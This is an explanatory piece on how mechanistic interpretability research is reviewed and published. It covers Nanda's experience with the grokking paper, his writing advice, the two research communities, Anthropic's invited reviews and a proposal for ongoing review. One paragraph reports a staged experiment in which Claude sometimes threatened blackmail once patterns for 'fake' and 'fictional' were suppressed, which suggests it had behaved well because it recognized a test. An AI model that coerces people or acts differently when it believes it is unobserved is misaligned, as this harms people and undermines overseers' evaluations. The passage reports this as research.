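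### Gains and costs

Nanda thought publishing at ICLR had made the grokking paper clearer and easier to cite, and had given the work legitimacy. The paper received more than 100 citations in under a year, although he called a good share of them "semi-fake" because other authors were citing it as a standard reference to show that the field existed. At least one researcher he mentored took up interpretability because of the paper.

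Still, Nanda estimated that less than half of the paper's field-building benefit came from academic publication. He thought Twitter, where the work got about 300,000 views, had done much more to make people aware of it. This is a rough guess about an unusually popular paper, and a researcher with fewer followers might rely more on a conference to find readers. Publication also matters more early in a career. Nanda thinks a first-author paper or two at a top conference can give a newcomer a real boost, and that PhD supervisors have some reason to steer students away from work that is hard to publish.

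In an online discussion about Redwood Research's output, Nanda estimated that seriously aiming for academic publication takes up more than 10–20% of a project. One of Redwood's critics replied that write-ups often become considerably clearer, and results more rigorous, during that time. The critic estimated that no more than 5% of a project was wasted, on tasks such as reformatting the paper and running experiments with predictable results because a reviewer wanted to see them.

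The two disagree less than these figures suggest. Nanda also values clear figures and solid evidence, and mainly objects to reshaping results to fit what reviewers look for. He did the grokking research before deciding to submit it, so the harm was limited to some speculation moved to an appendix and a title he disliked. He thought the harm could be far greater if authors chose projects to please reviewers. That harm would also be hard to see, because it would consist of studies nobody did.

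It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from reviewers. Chan did almost all the work of getting the paper into academic shape, and a skilled co-author with a deadline might have improved it about as much without reviews. This is also the view of an author whose paper was accepted, and authors who did the same work and were rejected would probably be less positive.

### Nanda's advice on writing papers

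After supervising more than 20 papers, Nanda (2025), in *Highly Opinionated Advice on How to Write ML Papers*, set out how to write one. He aimed the advice at finding the truth more than at getting into conferences, but most of it also answers objections that reviewers raise about circuit papers:

| Advice | Objection it helps to answer |
|---|---|
| Make one to three specific claims, and word each as strongly as the evidence allows | The paper overclaims, or covers only one model |
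| Run experiments whose results would differ between explanations | A wrong explanation could get the same score |
| Compare with the strongest rivals available | The baselines are missing or weak |
| Explain exactly what is new | Earlier work already did this |
| Discuss the limitations | The limitations section is too thin |

The first piece of advice determines how many models a paper needs. Nanda separates claims that something happens at least once from claims that it happens generally. One trustworthy example is enough for the first kind, and he cites the IOI paper's discovery of self-repair. Reviewers have little reason to demand a second model if the title, abstract and discussion all claim only that something happens at least once.

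Experiments that distinguish between competing explanations are harder to design than they sound. For *A Toy Model of Universality*, Nanda worked out from theory which algorithm the networks should use before the team had its main evidence. The evidence fit his theory, and he felt very confident. Later researchers found that the networks were using a different algorithm that involved the same branch of mathematics. An experiment can only rule out explanations that somebody has thought of, so such experiments reduce the risk of a wrong explanation but don't remove it.

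Nanda also recommends distrusting any exploratory result with a p-value above 0.001. He cites a study of 103 attempts to replicate psychology findings. Of the findings with a p-value of 0.005 or less, 74% replicated, compared with 28% of those between 0.005 and 0.05.

Nanda complains that many authors show only that their method gets decent results, which is evidence that it works but not that anyone should use it. He thinks this is especially common in mechanistic interpretability, where researchers need qualitative evidence and may neglect systematic comparison with baselines. He also tells authors to put real effort into the baselines, for instance by improving their prompts. Sparse autoencoders are a case where this mattered, since they looked promising until researchers compared them with well-made prompts and probes.

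Explaining what is new may matter as much as any experiment, because complaints about novelty best predicted scores at ICLR. Nanda's example is a paper showing that a single direction in a language model's internal vectors controls whether the model refuses a request. Researchers already knew that models represent many concepts as directions, and some had looked for a refusal direction, so Nanda and his co-authors had to explain what they had added, including much larger effects and tests on more models.

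Nanda thinks better of papers that admit their limitations, but isn't sure whether admitting them makes a paper easier or harder to publish. The IOI paper is some evidence that this can help, since the program chairs asked for a more critical discussion of its limitations.

In other respects, doing good science may not help a paper get accepted. Nanda counts careful replications and negative results as new knowledge, and suspects that many reviewers don't. He advises the researchers he mentors to do the best science they can for most of the project and package it for a conference only at the end. If the packaging made the paper worse, they can undo it before posting the public version. This is sensible, but it makes the effects of review harder to trace, because where the conference and public versions differ, the authors may have undone a change they made for reviewers.

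He also regrets that the standard format leaves out much of what researchers learn, such as which steps kept failing, what they misunderstood for months, and hunches they can't fully defend. He suggests putting these in an appendix or a blog post.

### Two research communities

Whether a result looks new depends partly on what the reviewer has read. Two communities study the internals of language models, and they tend to read different papers. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) traces how they became separate.

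The older one belongs to natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers handle human language. NLP researchers were analysing neural networks by 2016. They held the first BlackboxNLP workshop in 2018, and the main NLP conference, ACL, added a track for the subject in 2020.

The newer community started in computer vision. Chris Olah, then at OpenAI, coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish the study of circuits from work on saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect how a network classifies an image. Circuit analysis was new in computer vision, but when this group turned to language models in 2021, researchers in that field had already been studying attention heads and neurons for years.

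Many of the newcomers came from outside NLP, or outside machine learning altogether, and worried that AI threatened human survival. Until mid-2023 they shared most of their research on blogs, forums and chat servers, or at invitation-only workshops. Some people concerned about AI risk opposed publication because they feared it would speed up dangerous capabilities. Many NLP researchers did not know this work existed. Once it began to appear at conferences, NLP researchers complained on social media that the newcomers were reinventing old tools and ignoring earlier papers.

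Activation patching shows how confused the labels became. In a 2022 guide, Nanda credited the technique to a paper from that year, but Saphra and Wiegreffe trace its first use on neural networks to 2020. The guide also classed the technique as mechanistic and the paper that used it as not mechanistic. Saphra and Wiegreffe find four meanings of the word in use:

- research that identifies causal mechanisms inside a network
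- any research on a network's internals
- any research by the newer community
- all interpretability research

Knowing earlier NLP research matters for more than giving credit. Years before circuit researchers began testing their methods on scrambled networks, NLP researchers found that many badly designed probes seemed to extract more information from random vectors than from trained ones. A reviewer who remembers this will ask for a random control, and authors who have read only recent papers may mistake the request for a formality.

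Saphra and Wiegreffe had both worked in the older community, and their evidence for the complaints is a few social media posts, so the newcomers might describe the quarrel differently. They do credit the newcomers with making the field popular. The gap seems to have narrowed since. BlackboxNLP published *Copy Suppression*, under its new title, in 2024, and a year later ran the circuit-finding competition that used the MIB benchmark.

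### Four other places to publish

Anthropic publishes much of its interpretability research in its own online series, the Transformer Circuits Thread, which continues a series that Olah and colleagues at OpenAI published in Distill, an online journal. Authors can write as much as they want, and no outside reviewer can reject their work. Nanda thought Anthropic was probably right not to seek academic publication. He considered Distill's papers better than most conference papers but thought the journal had failed to influence academia.

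A recent example from the series is *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026), which studies Anthropic's language model Claude with a technique called the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. For each word in the model's vocabulary, the lens finds the internal pattern that makes the model more likely to output that word later. Researchers can then read the words a model is disposed to output, even if it never does.

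Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a shorter account for general readers, uses the example prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". Partway through, Claude forms an internal pattern representing "spider", a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced that pattern with the one for "ant", Claude answered 6 instead of 8. They call the set of these patterns the J-space and compare it to the global workspace that some neuroscientists believe exists in the brain, a small shared channel that makes information available to many specialised systems.

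Forum posts are quicker to publish and often attract detailed criticism. The IOI team wrote one about the lessons of their project. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer et al., 2026) points out that a comment on that post reports a causal scrubbing test of the circuit, with much weaker results than the published score would suggest. The comment is as useful as many conference reviews, but readers of the IOI paper could easily miss it.

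Authors can reach specialists through workshops such as BlackboxNLP. *Mechanistic?*, an essay on the history of the word, appeared there in 2024 and would have fit poorly at ICML. Saphra and Wiegreffe reported that the newer community still preferred general machine learning conferences and its own new workshops at that time. ACL's rules on preprints had discouraged some members of that community from submitting, but ACL has since changed those rules.

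*Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR), a peer-reviewed journal, suits papers too long for a conference's page limit. It published *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a survey by 29 authors from companies, universities and non-profit groups. The preprint's conclusion is on page 36, whereas Nanda describes the main text of a typical paper as nine pages. The survey combines views that not every author shares and proposes directions for research instead of defending one result, so reviewers who expected a new method and a table of scores would have had little to assess.

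### A review that Anthropic asked for

Anthropic also invited outside experts to comment on the global workspace paper and published their comments alongside it. One was Nanda, who leads a language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, a competitor. Nanda (2026), in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, called it "a fantastic paper" but judged its four main claims separately:

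| Claim | Nanda's verdict |
|---|---|
| Models keep intermediate results in a kind of working memory | Persuaded, though not of every detail |
| The J-lens finds this memory better than an older technique, the logit lens | Persuaded |
| The J-lens is useful in practice, for example in working out why a model misbehaved | Somewhat persuaded: it can suggest explanations but is less good at confirming them |
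| The memory resembles a global workspace | No strong opinion |

Nanda looked for other explanations of the evidence. When asked for the capital of the country that makes champagne, the model might first identify France and then look up its capital. Or it might combine a general representation of Frenchness with the concept of a capital city and reach "Paris" directly. In that case, swapping the pattern for France should change the answer about as well as swapping the pattern for Paris. In the relevant layers of Anthropic's model, swapping the country pattern worked significantly better, which favours the two-step explanation.

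Nanda was less convinced by an experiment on blackmail. In a staged scenario, Claude behaved well until Anthropic's researchers suppressed patterns for words like "fake" and "fictional", after which it sometimes threatened blackmail. The researchers suggested that Claude had behaved well partly because it recognized the scenario as a test. Nanda pointed out that suppressing those patterns may also stop the model from writing such words, which alone could change what it does next.

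Anthropic had given Nanda an advance draft, so he and two researchers he mentors, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, could repeat some of the experiments on an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B. They built the lens from 25 short texts instead of Anthropic's 1,000. The experiments on multilingual text and typing errors worked. For questions like the champagne one, swapping the final answer worked better than swapping the middle step, perhaps because the questions were too easy. The experiments on poetry and arithmetic failed, and Nanda thought his team's mistakes or a weaker model could be the reason. His replication supports the general idea, but he had named the poetry and arithmetic results among the most convincing evidence in the paper, and those still come only from Anthropic's model.

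Few anonymous reviewers could do this much. ICLR's main review period in 2022 lasted 12 days, and its guidelines don't ask reviewers to rerun experiments. A signed review also lets readers judge the reviewer's expertise and interests. Nanda's employer competes with Anthropic, which makes flattery less likely. But he had co-written earlier papers in the same series and already suspected that such a working memory existed.

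The comments also show some of the changes made in response to review, most of which readers of the IOI paper have to guess at. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) includes a contribution from Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped develop the workspace theory. They exchanged several rounds of comments with one of the paper's authors and write that the paper changed partly in response. They also mark which findings arrived after their first draft. For example, they had objected that the J-space seemed to hold about 25 concepts at once, far more than human working memory. Later analyses indicated that many of these concepts overlap and that the J-space holds only about six coherent ideas.

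Nanda and the neuroscientists could not stop the paper, since Anthropic had chosen them as reviewers and could ignore them. ICLR's chairs could tell the IOI authors to tone down their claims, and the authors had good reason to comply. An anonymous reviewer also risks less by telling well-known researchers that they have defined their task wrongly, as one told the IOI authors.

Some of the reviewers Anthropic invited had reservations about the comparison with the brain. Dehaene and Naccache considered the finding a landmark, but noted that the brain sustains its workspace through signals that loop back, which are largely absent in a language model. The Intrinsic Perspective's *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall of consciousness research*, which Anthropic did not commission, makes a similar objection much more harshly. But a company can stop inviting reviews when it expects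 bad ones, and most authors are not prominent enough to get invited reviews at all, so the practice works better as an addition to independent review than as a replacement.

### Reviewing that never ends

Lan and colleagues, most of whom work at the company Martian, propose supplementing peer review with a system that lets researchers keep checking papers after publication. They start from a disagreement about small networks that learn to combine symmetries, such as the rotations and reflections of a polygon. *A Toy Model of Universality* explained these networks with representation theory, which describes symmetries as matrices. A second paper explained the same behaviour with cosets, the equal-sized blocks into which a set of symmetries can be divided. ICML accepted the first in 2023 and the second in 2024. A third paper then concluded that both were partly right, but that differences in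 method had prevented a direct comparison.

The proposed system has three parts:

1. **A shared platform.** Researchers would post critiques, replications, failed experiments and unfinished results, and others could comment or continue the work at any time.
2. **Community guidelines.** Users would propose rules of good practice, argue over them with evidence, and revise them as the field changes.
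3. **Tools for tracing claims.** These would record which experiments and assumptions a claim depends on. If one of them turned out to be wrong, the system would lower its estimate of the claim and alert the people following it.

The platform would suit results like the causal scrubbing test of the IOI circuit, which are too small for a paper and easy to lose in a forum. It is less clear that the platform would have settled the disagreement over symmetries. Settling it took new research, and the third paper was already available as a preprint in October 2024, only a few months after the second was presented at ICML. The platform might, however, have alerted readers to the conflict sooner.

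Lan and colleagues acknowledge that guidelines could create a false sense of rigour. They illustrate the danger of a bad measure with an imaginary medical model that flags possible heart attacks. Researchers score the model's components by the probability of the label "urgent". When auditors switch to the logit difference between "urgent" and "not urgent", several supposedly important components turn out not to matter, and the main claim fails. The switch makes sense there, but someone still has to compare the measure with the claim, because a checklist that always preferred the logit difference would have approved the IOI paper's measure. That paper's reviewer objected because it defined the task as predicting the right name but measured only whether the right name scored higher than the wrong one.

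An open platform would also attract spam, and groups could manipulate its votes. Lan and colleagues suggest letting readers filter for verified experts, and using language models to judge whether an argument is sound before counting a vote. But expert filters could favour established researchers, and a language model can rate a weak argument highly because it is fluent. Lan and colleagues treat any automatic score as a suggestion for people to check. This is wise, but it leaves much of the work to volunteers.

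Finding those volunteers may be the hardest part. Researchers get little credit for checking other people's results, so the platform would give each user a public record of reviews and contributions, like the one programmers have on GitHub. That record would help someone's career only if employers and universities took it seriously, which they are unlikely to do until the platform has many users. Lan and colleagues have not yet recruited anyone, and say they may use surveys and workshops to test whether researchers would take part.
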